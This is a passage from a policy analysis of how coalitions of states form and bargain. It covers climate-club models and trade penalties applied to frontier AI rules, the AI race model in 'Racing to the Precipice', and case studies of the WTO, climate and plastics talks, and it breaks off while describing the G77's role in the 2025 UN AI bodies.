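How much a small bloc improves on no cooperation depends partly on whether compliance is all or nothing. The ten-state example assumes it is, which makes small blocs look more effective, because each member of a bloc of three does as much as it would in a coalition of ten. Nordhaus instead lets countries choose how far to cut emissions. Ten identical countries form five pairs, and each pair considers only the damage to its own members. The average carbon price is twice what it would be without cooperation, but only a fifth of the efficient level. AI rules could resemble either case. A duty to let inspectors into a data centre is close to all or nothing, while spending on safety research can vary, and a small bloc would probably spend too little.

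Differences between states reduce the gains further. Finus reports a climate model with twelve world regions, in which the total benefit over a century is $1,960 billion without cooperation and $6,031 billion with full cooperation. No coalition was stable when any region was free to join, whether the model allowed one coalition or several at once. Some coalitions were stable when each existing member could veto newcomers. The best single coalition, made up of China and the energy exporters, secured about 6 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, and the best set of three secured about 12 per cent.

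The veto helps because a new member can cause existing ones to leave. In this model, each coalition cuts emissions wherever that is cheapest, often in China, and the size of the cuts reflects the benefits to all its members. If a rich region that benefits a lot from cuts joins, the coalition cuts more, and members with cheap cuts bear much of the cost and may leave. A coalition that can refuse entry therefore sometimes lasts longer than one open to everybody, although it will also be smaller.

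Payments between members helped more than allowing several coalitions. When the members of a single open coalition divided their joint gains in proportion to current emissions, the United States, China, eastern Europe and the energy exporters formed a stable group that secured about 36 per cent of the possible gain. Division by population, which favours poor countries and which many people would consider fairer, did worse at keeping important members in, and the resulting stable coalition secured only about 6 per cent.

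Agreements can also divide a problem by subject instead of by membership. *Contrasting future paths for an evolving global climate regime* concludes that a single agreement with national emission targets might be more cost-effective, but that a loose set of smaller ones, each enforced in its own way, would probably sustain more effort. An AI equivalent might separate rules on chip exports from rules on model testing, so that a dispute over one would not have to end the other.

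### Making it costly to stay outside

A penalty on outsiders can get states to join a coalition and stay in it when voluntary restraint cannot. When at least three of the ten states comply, an outsider that joins loses 5 and gains 2 from its own compliance, a net loss of 3. Any penalty above 3 therefore makes joining worthwhile. Under a penalty of 4, a state that left the full coalition would get 14 instead of 15, so all ten states stay and none incurs the penalty.

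Nordhaus built his climate club on this idea. Members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested it in a model with 15 regions:

- **No tariff.** Nobody joined at any carbon price. When he started the model with the industrialised countries that had taken on targets under the Kyoto Protocol, their coalition collapsed.
- **$25 a ton.** A tariff of about 2 or 3 per cent was enough to bring in all the regions.
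- **$50 a ton.** A 5 per cent tariff secured more than 90 per cent of the possible gains.
- **$100 a ton.** Even a 10 per cent tariff, the highest he tried, left some regions outside.

Joining a club of the other rich countries at $25 a ton would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year if there were no tariff, but with a 4 per cent tariff it would gain $44.1 billion. Most of the difference comes from tariffs the United States would levy on the remaining outsiders, and that income would shrink as they joined. But joining would also spare it the tariffs it would face as an outsider, which would cost it $15.6 billion, and that saving alone is enough to make joining worthwhile.

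The results for $100 a ton show that a penalty that secures modest rules may fail to secure strict ones. In the ten-state example, raising the cost of compliance from 5 to 8 doubles the penalty needed from 3 to 6. In AI, a duty to report large training runs would cost a state with frontier labs little, but a limit on training could cost it a great deal. A trade penalty large enough to make the state accept the reporting duty might not make it accept a limit.

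The penalty also depends on how many states impose it. Suppose each member can take 0.5 from an outsider by restricting trade. A club of three imposes a penalty of only 1.5, so nobody else joins. Once seven states are in, the penalty is 3.5 and the rest join. Both the club of three and full membership are stable, and moving from the first to the second requires four states to join at about the same time. A treaty can make this easier by postponing all obligations until seven states have ratified it.

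A club might also start with a core group and ask less of the others. In *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024), the United States and the European Union form a stable first tier, and other countries must set a carbon price at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average or face tariffs. First-tier members have a reason to raise their own prices, because the price required of other countries then rises too. Under this arrangement, global emission cuts are four and a half times what they would be without coordination.

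Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and his plan includes changes to trade law that would forbid them to. Retaliation could break up the club. In the ten-state example, if each of the seven outsiders takes 0.5 from each of the three members, membership is worth 1 − 3.5 = −2.5, and the members leave. However, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts members' trade with outsiders in the chemicals it controls, shows that states will sometimes accept trade penalties.

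### What changes for frontier AI

In the pollution examples, each state's compliance helps by the same amount. Frontier AI could differ in two ways that have opposite effects.

#### When the least careful developer sets the risk

One dangerous system may be enough to cause a catastrophe, however careful the other developers are. Suppose only two of the ten states host frontier labs, and every state gains 20 if both comply but nothing if either refuses. A state that complies still loses 5. If one complies, the other gets 15 by complying and 0 by refusing, so neither wants to leave and no penalty is necessary.

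The agreement can fail if the lab hosts do not trust each other to comply. Each of the two loses 5 if it complies and the other does not, so complying makes sense only if it thinks the chance that the other will comply is above 25 per cent. Trust is harder to sustain with more lab hosts. If there were five, and each gave every other an independent 70 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all four others complied would be 24 per cent, below the 25 per cent needed. None of them would then comply, even though they would all be better off if everyone did. The spread of frontier capability to more countries could therefore undo an agreement even if the governments' aims stayed the same.

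Compliance by the eight states without labs has no direct effect in this case, but these states matter if one of the lab hosts cares less about safety. If that host gains only 4 from a safe outcome, it will refuse to pay 5. The eight gain 20 each, so they could easily pay it the missing 1. They could also close their markets to its products, penalise it in other trade, or withhold inputs such as chipmaking machines, if they have any that it needs.

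Real risks are probably a mixture. If each developer adds its own small chance of an accident, every lab that complies lowers the total risk a little, and the states that host labs again have an incentive to free-ride.

#### When the first to build gains a decisive lead

If a state outside an agreement expects the first builder of some very powerful system to dominate the others, it will use the members' restraint to get ahead, not just enjoy the agreement's benefits. The members know this, so they may be unwilling to restrain themselves while any serious competitor stays out.

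Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system is safe with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

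When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses 0.3, because if it chose more safety, the runner-up could cut its own precautions and win. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the runner-up is more willing to let a careful rival win, so the leader can choose 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

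Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that additional teams, greater enmity and better information about capabilities can all increase the danger. Better information can do so partly because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to take more risks. Inspectors who reported how advanced each lab was but could not enforce safety rules might therefore increase the danger.

The formula also suggests that a coalition can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on which teams join. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, with an enmity of 1. The leader's margin is 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If the top two form a coalition and its capability is still 0.8, their lead over the third is 0.5 and the chance of disaster drops to 50 per cent. But if the second and third form a coalition and reach 0.78, the leader's margin shrinks to 0.02 and the chance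 of disaster rises to 98 per cent.

These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. In the model, teams compete in a single race for a single prize and choose their precautions only once. If followers tend to trail the leaders by a few months, as Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models suggested in 2025, being first may be worth less than it is in the model, and teams would have less reason to skimp on precautions.

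#### When a state would enter a treaty and stay in it

Pollution models of the kind described above usually assume that states that join an agreement also comply with it. In a race, secret violation is a large part of the problem. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider AI chips with an added processor that could prove to other states how a chip had been used, or block forbidden uses. To see whether a treaty that relied on such chips would last, they model two rival powers that each decide whether to keep to it or secretly defect. A power keeps to the treaty if

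U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

U(W) is the value of winning an AI race without a catastrophe, on a scale where continued cooperation is worth 1. P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides. P(W | D) is the probability that a power that defects first wins the race. The left side is the expected value of defecting. The model assumes that the treaty collapses into an open race as soon as anyone detects a violation, and that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, with both worth 0.

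Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U(W), the value of winning, and 10 per cent for P(doom). The treaty then holds as long as a defector's chance of winning is below 74 per cent, and they think fast detection would probably keep the chance below that limit. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 per cent. They acknowledge that most states would prefer defeat by a rival to destruction by AI. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, with winning still worth 1.5, the limit is about 68 per cent.

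The same condition applies to joining, except that one power may start well ahead. With the suggested values, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning by its own estimate values the race at 1.08. This is slightly more than the 1 it would get from the treaty, so it refuses to join. If it thought the risk of catastrophe was 20 per cent instead of 10, it would value the race at 0.96 and join. The other power, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, values the race at only 0.27. It could therefore get the leader to join by conceding something worth a little over 0.08, and still be far better off than in a race.

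Third states could help meet this condition even if they have no labs. Payments and market access can raise the treaty's value to the leader. Control over chips or chipmaking machines can reduce a defector's chance of winning, and so can intelligence that exposes a secret data centre. But the condition also counts against helping only the power that is behind. The leader may then want a treaty more, but the follower may want it less because its chance of winning has improved.

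Some versions of the technology would also change what happens when members disagree. Aarne and Petrie describe chips whose rules expire after a set period. If the governments that approve the rules cannot agree on new ones, the chips lock down, so deadlock would stop work at the labs instead of leaving it unregulated. Any government with a veto could then refuse to approve new rules until the others made concessions. One solution is to let a majority, or even a single approver, extend the old rules. Smaller states could share one vote among the approvers as a bloc, which would give them a reason to join but also add a veto over stricter rules.

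Chips that block violations may also be worse at keeping a treaty together than chips that only reveal them. A state that found a way around the block would gain a large advantage over rivals whose chips were still restricted. If the chips only reveal violations, other states can respond quickly, but every state then has unrestricted computing power to put into a race.

### Certifying states

The International AI Organisation that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 would be a club for civilian AI. Each state would write and enforce its own rules for its developers, and the organisation would check whether those rules met an international standard. It would not certify firms or individual models. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the proposal suggested a compute threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's.

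Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised hardware to those jurisdictions. If these sanctions were voluntary, a state could keep buying cheaper uncertified products while others bore the cost of the ban. Certification could instead require both measures, so that a state that did this would lose its own certificate.

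The main objection is that the penalty may not be credible. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that trade restrictions strong enough to matter may lack credibility and legitimacy. Nordhaus's proposal avoids part of this problem because a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it, but an import ban on AI would usually hurt the importer. Suppose each member loses 1 from a ban and would gain 2 if the outsider joined. The threat is worth making, but if the outsider refuses anyway, the members lose 1 and gain nothing. An outsider that expects them to give up will not join.

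Members would lose little by shutting out a small country without labs, but doing so would barely improve safety. If the United States were uncertified, members would lose access to most of the leading models, and to Nvidia's chips if Washington retaliated. The threat of exclusion is therefore most credible against the states that contribute least to the risk, unless at least one of the two leading powers is already a member.

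If only one of them is, the other can lead a rival club. With five of the ten states in a complying club and five outside it, each outsider loses trade only with the five members. At 0.5 per member, the penalty is 2.5, below the 3 needed to make it join. Members of the complying club would even gain by switching to the rival club, until only three were left. Larger penalties would not necessarily help, because the outsiders could build their own supply chains and depend less on the members' trade. An AI version of this split would have frontier labs on both sides, and each club would have to consider whether its safety rules were giving the other a lead.

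## What happened when blocs negotiated trade, climate and plastics rules?

In the bargaining models, a united coalition can either win better terms or cause a deadlock, depending on what it asks for and how it handles doubters. The evidence comes mainly from case studies of negotiations on trade, climate and plastics. All of these negotiations ran by consensus in practice, so any group that held firm could block a text. The coalitions differed in what they demanded and how well they stayed together.

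### Two coalitions at Doha

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) decide by consensus, but a small economy that blocks a text on its own can expect pressure from larger ones. Developing countries form coalitions partly so that none of them has to refuse alone.

The Like-Minded Group had about 14 members by 2001, including Cuba, India, Kenya, Malaysia and Pakistan. It worked by informal consensus and took positions on many subjects. It mainly demanded that rich countries fix the problems developing countries had faced in carrying out earlier trade agreements. It also opposed talks on four new subjects, the "Singapore issues" (investment, competition policy, government procurement and customs procedures).

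Narlikar and Odell (2006), in *The strict distributive strategy for a bargaining coalition*, studied the Like Minded Group (LMG) of developing countries in the WTO from 1998 to 2001. The group made detailed proposals that would have shifted value from rich countries to poor ones, and it refused rich countries any gain until they had granted its demands. Raghavan (2001), in *LMG caution against 'misperceptions' about new round*, reported that in July 2001 several of the group's ambassadors insisted that WTO members were far from a consensus on a new round of trade talks, but ministers launched one in Doha four months later. Narlikar and Odell conclude that the group suffered a major loss and made relatively small gains, although it helped to delay another loss. They present this single case as suggesting a hypothesis, not testing one.

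The group broke up in the last stage of the conference. Narlikar and Tussie (2003), in *Bargaining Together in Cancun*, explain why such coalitions tend to break up. If a coalition demands a lot and offers nothing, the other side may find it cheaper to make separate deals with some of its members. Suppose fourteen states demand concessions that would cost the rich countries 100. If a favour worth 5 wins over each of six members, and the other eight then give up, the rich countries pay only 30. The eight may well give up, because each fears being the last to object. A strong leader, in this case India, can make this worse, because smaller members may take a favour believing that the leader will carry on without them.

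A second coalition at the same conference did much better. The WTO's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, obliges members to protect patents. It also lets a government issue a compulsory licence for a local firm to make a patented drug without the owner's permission, on conditions that include paying the owner. Developing countries wanted an assurance that they could use such licences without facing a WTO complaint. In June 2001 Brazil submitted their case to the WTO in a paper, *TRIPS and Public Health* (2001), on behalf of the African Group and 17 countries including itself. They asked members to make sure that TRIPS did not undermine governments' right to set their own health policies.

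By the time of the conference, the coalition had more than 80 members, a majority of the WTO, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *WTO Declaration on TRIPS and Health*. It stayed together even though the United States, the European Union, Japan and Switzerland tried to divide it. Ministers adopted a declaration stating that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" members from protecting public health.

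Sell and Odell (2006), in *Reframing the issue*, explain how a coalition without obvious power made significant gains against drug companies and their home governments. Much of their explanation concerns how the coalition and its allies presented the dispute. Drug companies had treated it as a question of property rights, but campaigners in rich countries presented it as a question of saving lives, and the press adopted their framing. A 2008 journal article, which The Communication Initiative summarises in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines*, adds that the coalition was large, stayed together and eventually settled for what it could get.

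Almost every member of the Like-Minded Group also belonged to the health coalition, either by name or through the African Group. Both coalitions negotiated at the same conference under the same decision rule, so the weakness of their members cannot explain why the health coalition did so much better. The difference in their demands is a more likely explanation. The Like-Minded Group wanted costly changes on many subjects, whereas the health coalition mostly wanted other WTO members to confirm a right that TRIPS already contained. But the health coalition also had public sympathy and was more willing to compromise, and two cases are too few to show how much each of these factors mattered.

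Luck may also have played a part. Canada sided with the opponents before the conference but changed its position there. *Canada and access to medicines in developing countries* reports that some observers thought it wanted to avoid embarrassment. A month earlier, during an anthrax scare, Canada had itself threatened to override the German company Bayer's patent on an antibiotic.

The victory was also smaller than it looked. Activists complained that rich countries had blocked the legally binding language that most members wanted. A licence to manufacture is of little use to countries without drug factories, and the declaration left open what they should do. WTO members later agreed on a way for such countries to import generic drugs, but the system produced only one licence in its first six years.

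### A united coalition and no deal at Cancún

In August 2003, a month before the WTO's conference in Cancún, the European Union and the United States proposed a joint text on farm trade. Exporters such as Brazil had hoped that Washington would back freer trade, and countries that protected their farms had hoped for support from Europe. Brazil and India responded by drafting a rival text, which 18 other countries, including China, signed. Egypt and Kenya joined later. Narlikar and Tussie call this coalition the G22, though it is better known as the G20 of developing countries.

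The G20 demanded that rich countries cut their farm subsidies much further than the joint text proposed and phase out export subsidies. Countries joined the group by agreeing to its common proposal, so the drafters first had to settle disagreements among the members. India wanted to protect a farming population of about 650 million, while Argentina and Brazil wanted bigger markets for their exports. The proposal combined two formulas for cutting tariffs and exempted developing countries from some obligations.

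Several observers at Cancún expected the group to break up as the Like-Minded Group had. Delegates told Narlikar and Tussie that the United States had offered import quotas to some Central American members and had threatened to slow regional trade integration. The smaller members stayed, apparently because Brazil, China and India showed no sign of disagreeing with each other. Ismail notes in a working paper on a related coalition that, according to Narlikar's research, size also helps hold such groups together, as do benefits that large members give small ones, such as better access to their markets.

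The conference failed anyway. Frontline (2003) reported that ministers planned to discuss farm trade after resolving the Singapore issues, but they never got that far. Botswana, speaking for African states, refused any deal that included even one of the four issues, South Korea insisted on all four, and the chair closed the conference.

Narlikar and Tussie think the talks would probably have failed over agriculture too. They suggest that the European Union and the United States underestimated the G20 because earlier coalitions had collapsed, and so saw little need to improve their offer. If they are right, a coalition known for breaking up can cause a deadlock when it holds together, because the other side does not learn that the threat is real until the talks have failed.

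The study also considers explanations that give the G20 less credit. Agriculture did not come up on the last day, so nobody knows whether the coalition would have survived a final round of offers. The European Union and the United States may not have cared enough about the trade round to try very hard to split the coalition. The study is a working paper that was not peer reviewed, and it relies on interviews with delegates who had reason to present their coalition favorably.

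Narlikar and Tussie advise coalitions to unite behind a high demand at first and trade concessions near the end. This requires a fallback position that all members have accepted in advance. Delegates told them that developing countries often struggle to agree on one common position, let alone two. *Developing Country Coalitions at the WTO* (2007) argues that the WTO's legal structure helps developing-country coalitions last in some cases and hinders them in others.

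In 2015, WTO members agreed to abolish farm export subsidies, so the failure at Cancún delayed a deal on that issue by twelve years but did not prevent it.

An older case suggests that a coalition may do better if it recruits from both sides. In the mid-1980s the United States wanted trade rules to cover services such as banking. Ten developing countries, including Brazil and India, refused to discuss this and wrote a draft that left services out. Twenty other developing countries studied the question and then formed a coalition with nine of the smaller rich countries. This "Café au Lait" coalition, led by Colombia and Switzerland, wrote the draft that ministers used as the basis for launching the Uruguay Round in 1986. Narlikar and Tussie attribute its success to its focus on a single subject, which left members free to make concessions. But its draft was also much closer than the ten countries'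 draft to what the United States wanted. Most later attempts to copy the coalition were short-lived, because states joined several coalitions with conflicting aims or left when another subject mattered more to them.

### The G77 and its rivals in the climate talks

The G77 and China bloc agrees on its positions by consensus, and its chair speaks for all members. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, the bloc demanded that rich countries accept further binding emission cuts under the Kyoto Protocol and pay poor countries to deal with climate change, but it could not agree on what its own members should do. Tuvalu and other small islands wanted a new binding treaty that would also cover the large emerging economies, but China and India did not.

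President Obama and the leaders of Brazil, China, India and South Africa settled the last points of the Copenhagen Accord. It set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C and promised poor countries $100 billion a year by 2020, but it contained no binding emissions cuts. Several states, among them Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela, objected in the closing session, so the conference could only "take note" of the accord rather than adopt it. Sudan chaired the G77 at the time and was opposing a text that the bloc's most powerful members had negotiated.

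The weak result probably had more to do with the United States and China than with the split in the G77. The US Senate had not passed a climate law, and China resisted international checks on its emissions. A more united G77 could hardly have changed either of these. How much a single objecting state can block also depends partly on who chairs the talks. A year after the accord, the parties adopted most of its substance over Bolivia's objection, because the conference's Mexican president ruled that consensus did not give a single state a veto.

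At the 2015 Paris climate conference, some G77 members worked with rich countries instead. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, brought together island states, African countries and the European Union in the High Ambition Coalition. The United States joined during the conference, and Brazil joined just before it ended. The coalition wanted the treaty to mention a 1.5°C limit on warming and to require regular reviews of national targets. It had no voting procedure and did not negotiate as a bloc. Governments joined by publicly supporting its aims.

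The Paris Agreement commits states to try to keep warming within 1.5°C and to submit new targets every five years. The coalition deserves some credit, particularly for the temperature limit. It also made it harder to present the remaining disputes as poor countries against rich ones. But the United States and China had announced their emission targets together a year earlier, and the treaty let each state choose its own target, which avoided the dispute that had caused the most trouble at Copenhagen. States would therefore probably have agreed on some treaty without the coalition, though perhaps a weaker one.

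The G77 achieved its best result at the 2022 climate conference in Sharm el-Sheikh, where governments agreed to create a fund for "loss and damage", the harm from climate change that vulnerable countries cannot avoid by adapting. Those countries had asked for such money for about thirty years, and rich countries had resisted, partly because they feared legal liability. Pakistan chaired the G77 that year, and floods had covered much of the country a few months before the conference. The whole bloc insisted on a fund. The European Union dropped its opposition near the end, and the United States followed. Governments put off deciding who would pay and how much. The first pledges, a year later, came to about $700 million, a tiny fraction of most estimates of the need.

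Developing countries found it easier to unite in 2022 than in 2009 because the fund they demanded required no money from them. The climate convention does not oblige developing countries to provide finance, so Saudi Arabia could support the fund as readily as Tuvalu. Seeking a common position on fossil fuels would divide the two countries.

States have responded to such differences by forming more groups. *Coalitions in the Climate Change Negotiations* (2020), edited by Carola Klöck, Paula Castro, Florian Weiler and Lau Øfjord Blaxekjær, describes how coalitions have multiplied since the first climate conference in 1995 and how states have come to belong to several at once. Its contributors mostly study why groups form and how they work. It is harder to establish whether having more coalitions has made agreement more likely, because the subjects under negotiation and the balance of power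 changed over the same years.

#### From Belém to Antalya

The same dispute led to a weak text at one recent conference and no text at another, held a year apart. At Belém in 2025, 82 countries demanded a phase-out of fossil fuels and 22 producers opposed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *COP30 heads into a final showdown* (2025). The European Union's climate commissioner said the EU would not accept the draft under any circumstances. The conference still ended with a deal, but Dinakar (2025) reported in *Kicking climate can down the road amid fears of another weak summit* that it contained no phase-out plan.

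At the COP31 climate talks in Antalya in November 2026, the European Union did oppose the final draft, as did Britain, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the 22 members of the Arab League, defended it, and China accepted it despite some reservations, as 1news.az reported in *Antalya deadlock*. The first draft had mentioned fossil fuels, but later ones did not, after Russia and the Arab states objected, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Verdict*, a campaigners' account. The talks overran by almost 50 hours and ended without an overall decision, though governments adopted texts on separate subjects, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

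Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, said that some countries had insisted on mentioning fossil fuels while others had threatened to veto any text that did, according to The News International's *COP31 Climate Talks* (2026). This closely resembles the model in which two blocs commit to fixed positions and both get nothing. A deal was probably possible, because all of these governments had accepted a text in 2023 that called for a transition away from fossil fuels. But some of the states that refused the draft may have preferred no text to one that seemed to withdraw the earlier commitment, so they would not call the result a failure.

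Panama, Saudi Arabia and the Marshall Islands all belong to the G77, so the bloc could not take a side. The African Group, whose members also belong to the G77, complained that the draft gave no baseline for measuring the promise governments had made a year earlier to triple adaptation money by 2035. allAfrica reports that the European Union also resisted calls for substantial new finance. The EU wanted more ambition on fossil fuels but offered African governments little of what they wanted most. A package that covered both might have brought it more allies, though it probably would not have moved Saudi Arabia.

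### Plastics

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly decided that states should negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution, covering plastic from production to disposal. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of production. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production and would rather deal with waste, as the Associated Press reported in KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. Members of both camps issue joint statements but have no procedure that could commit a doubtful government.

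The committee's draft rules would allow a two-thirds vote if all efforts at consensus failed. Several states, including oil producers, contested this in 2023, and the committee has worked by consensus since. A vote would not have easily solved the problem, because the states that want production limits would be about 29 votes short of two thirds if every UN member took part. Even if the limits passed, the opposing states, which include some of the largest producers, could decline to ratify.

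The plastics talks in Busan ended in December 2024 without a treaty. Talks in Geneva then collapsed in August 2025, as The New Indian Express reported in *UN Plastics treaty talks regain momentum*. The chair had offered a draft without production limits, which many of the ambitious states rejected, and his revision satisfied neither camp. He resigned, and states met for one day in February 2026 to choose a successor, without negotiating on substance, according to EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*.

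Failure hurts the ambitious states more than the oil producers, who can carry on as before without a treaty and so have little reason to compromise. The ambitious states may still be right to refuse a weak treaty. Suppose a treaty on waste alone is worth 2 to them, one with production limits is worth 10, and accepting the first would rule out the second. Refusing then makes sense if they think the chance of eventually getting production limits is above 20 per cent. Each failed session gives them a reason to lower that estimate.

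The new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, still wants a treaty that every state accepts, as he said in The New Indian Express' *Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair*. Campaigners complained in August 2026 that his paper to guide the negotiators diluted key measures, according to SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026). By December the paper included optional wording that would exclude production, or levels of production, from the treaty. Cordano defends this as an attempt to include everybody, but a chair who needs every state's consent has a reason to make concessions to the states most willing to walk away. Delegates can still strike out the wording when they meet in Nairobi in March 2027.

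### Which patterns recur?

| Coalition | Main demand | How it decided | Did it stay united? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-Minded Group, 1998–2001 | Relief from earlier trade rules; no new subjects | Informal consensus | No | A new trade round, with small gains for the group |
| Health coalition, 2001 | Confirmation that states may override drug patents | Joint texts | Yes | A declaration without the binding language it wanted |
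| G20, Cancún 2003 | Deep cuts to rich countries' farm subsidies | Common text, drafted by Brazil and India | Yes | No agreement |
| G77, Copenhagen 2009 | Binding cuts by rich countries, and finance | Consensus | No | An accord that the conference only noted |
| High Ambition Coalition, Paris 2015 | A 1.5°C limit and regular reviews | No formal rule | Yes, loosely | A treaty under which states choose their own targets |
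| G77, Sharm el-Sheikh 2022 | A loss-and-damage fund | Consensus | Yes | A fund without fixed contributions |
| European Union, island states and others, Antalya 2026 | A mention of the move away from fossil fuels | No joint rule | Yes | No overall decision |
| States in favour of plastic production limits, since 2022 | Limits on production | No joint rule | Mostly | No treaty so far |

Unity alone is a poor predictor of whether talks will succeed. Six of the eight coalitions stayed more or less united, and three of those six got an agreement. Unity does seem to affect whose terms prevail. The other two coalitions, the Like-Minded Group and the G77 at Copenhagen, split internally, and others wrote the text.

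The size of the demand better separates the successes from the failures. The three united coalitions that succeeded asked for things their opponents could grant without accepting a definite cost: an interpretation of an existing treaty, a long-term aim, and a fund with no amounts attached. At Cancún and in the plastics talks, the coalitions' demands directly threatened an industry. Antalya fits this pattern less well, because the disputed words only repeated what governments had accepted three years earlier. Oil producers may have feared that each repetition would make the commitment firmer.

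Coalitions of weaker states have won declarations, aims and institutions more often than payments or restraint. Such gains can still be worth having, since states can build on them later, but they give little reason to expect a similar coalition to win enforceable limits on an industry.

The cases also fit Meunier's argument that rigidity works best for a party defending the status quo. Oil producers have done well by holding out because they lose little when talks fail. The Like-Minded Group held out for change and did badly, except where it was resisting something new.

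One of the theory's more hopeful predictions is that a bloc helps most when the forum needs consensus but the bloc can overrule its own doubters. This remains untested because none of these coalitions took its positions by majority vote.

### How much weight can the cases bear?

Eight cases can cover at most a quarter of the 32 possible combinations of five yes-or-no features, such as whether the coalition stayed united and whether it included both rich and poor countries. The cases are also among the most dramatic, because researchers and journalists write much more about collapses and surprise victories than about routine meetings where blocs settle their differences quietly. If blocs usually make such meetings easier, these cases would understate how much blocs help.

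Steiner (2021), in *Developing State Coalition-Building*, notes that Narlikar links developing countries' use of hold-out tactics to the gap between their capabilities and those of rich countries. If states hold out because they have little to offer in return, that weakness may explain their poor results as much as the tactic does.

The preferences of the great powers, rather than the coalitions, could explain nearly every outcome. The United States and Europe wanted a new trade round in 2001 and got one. The United States and China had no common position in 2009 but had one by 2015. The United States sent no delegation to Antalya. In some of these cases, the coalitions may have influenced only the wording of a result that the great powers had largely decided. The health declaration and the loss-and-damage fund are the best evidence against this view, because powerful governments opposed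 both and then gave way.

Power also shifted between states over the period. Narlikar's later research found that rising powers make the trade system more prone to deadlock, according to a summary her university submitted to REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. Some of the deadlock that observers blame on blocs may therefore have occurred because more governments were strong enough to refuse a deal.

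### Where frontier AI differs

Far fewer states matter for frontier AI. At Cancún, the G20 could withhold the consent that the European Union and the United States needed for new trade rules. The United States and China could limit their own labs without anyone else's consent, so a bloc of states without labs has less to withhold. The nearest precedent is Copenhagen, where a handful of leaders wrote the text and the other governments could only decide whether to endorse it. With fewer essential parties, a deal should be easier to reach, but a single refusal can leave most of the problem unaddressed.

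Delay is also more harmful for AI. Climate negotiators took six years to get from the Copenhagen summit to the Paris Agreement, and the plastics talks are now in their fifth year. Open-weight models may trail the leading ones by only a few months, so many more developers could reach a given capability while diplomats were still negotiating rules for it. Creating an institution first and settling its obligations later, as governments did with the loss-and-damage fund, would be riskier for AI than for climate finance. But governments can change position quickly after a shock. Canada reversed itself within weeks of the anthrax scare, and the floods in Pakistan strengthened a claim that rich countries had resisted for decades.

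Finally, private companies control frontier AI more tightly than drug companies control a medicine. A patent describes how to make the drug, so a government that overrides the patent can often have a local firm produce it. The health coalition therefore mainly needed rich countries to stop objecting. A government that declared a right to use a leading closed model would still lack the weights and, in most cases, enough chips to run them. States that want access to such models need active help from the companies and their host governments, which is more than the health coalition had to win at Doha.

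## Does the developing-country bloc help or hinder rules on frontier AI?

The G77 and China is the largest bloc in the UN's talks on AI. It settles its positions by consensus, as it does in the climate talks. The Group lists China as a member, but the Chinese government describes itself as a supporter, which is why the bloc's name mentions China separately. China's presence matters more for AI than for most subjects, because China hosts frontier labs and hardly any other member does.

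The developing-country bloc could help by giving the rules votes and legitimacy and by accepting safety rules in return for access to technology. It could also hinder them by filling the agenda with other subjects, settling for weak texts, or sparing one of the two leading AI powers from pressure.

### What the Group obtained in 2025

The UN has two AI bodies that serve its whole membership: a panel of scientists and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. An advisory body that the Secretary-General convened in 2023, not the Group, proposed both after finding that existing cooperation left developing countries out, according to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans*. Governments accepted the idea in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 but left the details for later.

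Talks on the details began in January 2025 and had produced a first draft and four revisions by mid-July, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, and Kenya represented the Group. The General Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 26 August. Forty experts sit on the panel for three years in a personal capacity, under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). They write an annual report that cannot prescribe policy. The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and cannot make binding decisions. Neither body can deal with military AI.

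Speaking for the Group of 77 (2025) on the day of the adoption, Iraq said the Group's first priority had been capacity-building, or helping developing countries build skills, institutions and infrastructure. The Group had also wanted a role in nominating the experts, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity for both bodies. The drafts, published by the United Nations as *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), give a rough idea of how much of this it got.

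| What the Group wanted | Draft of 4 June | Draft of 17 July | Final resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
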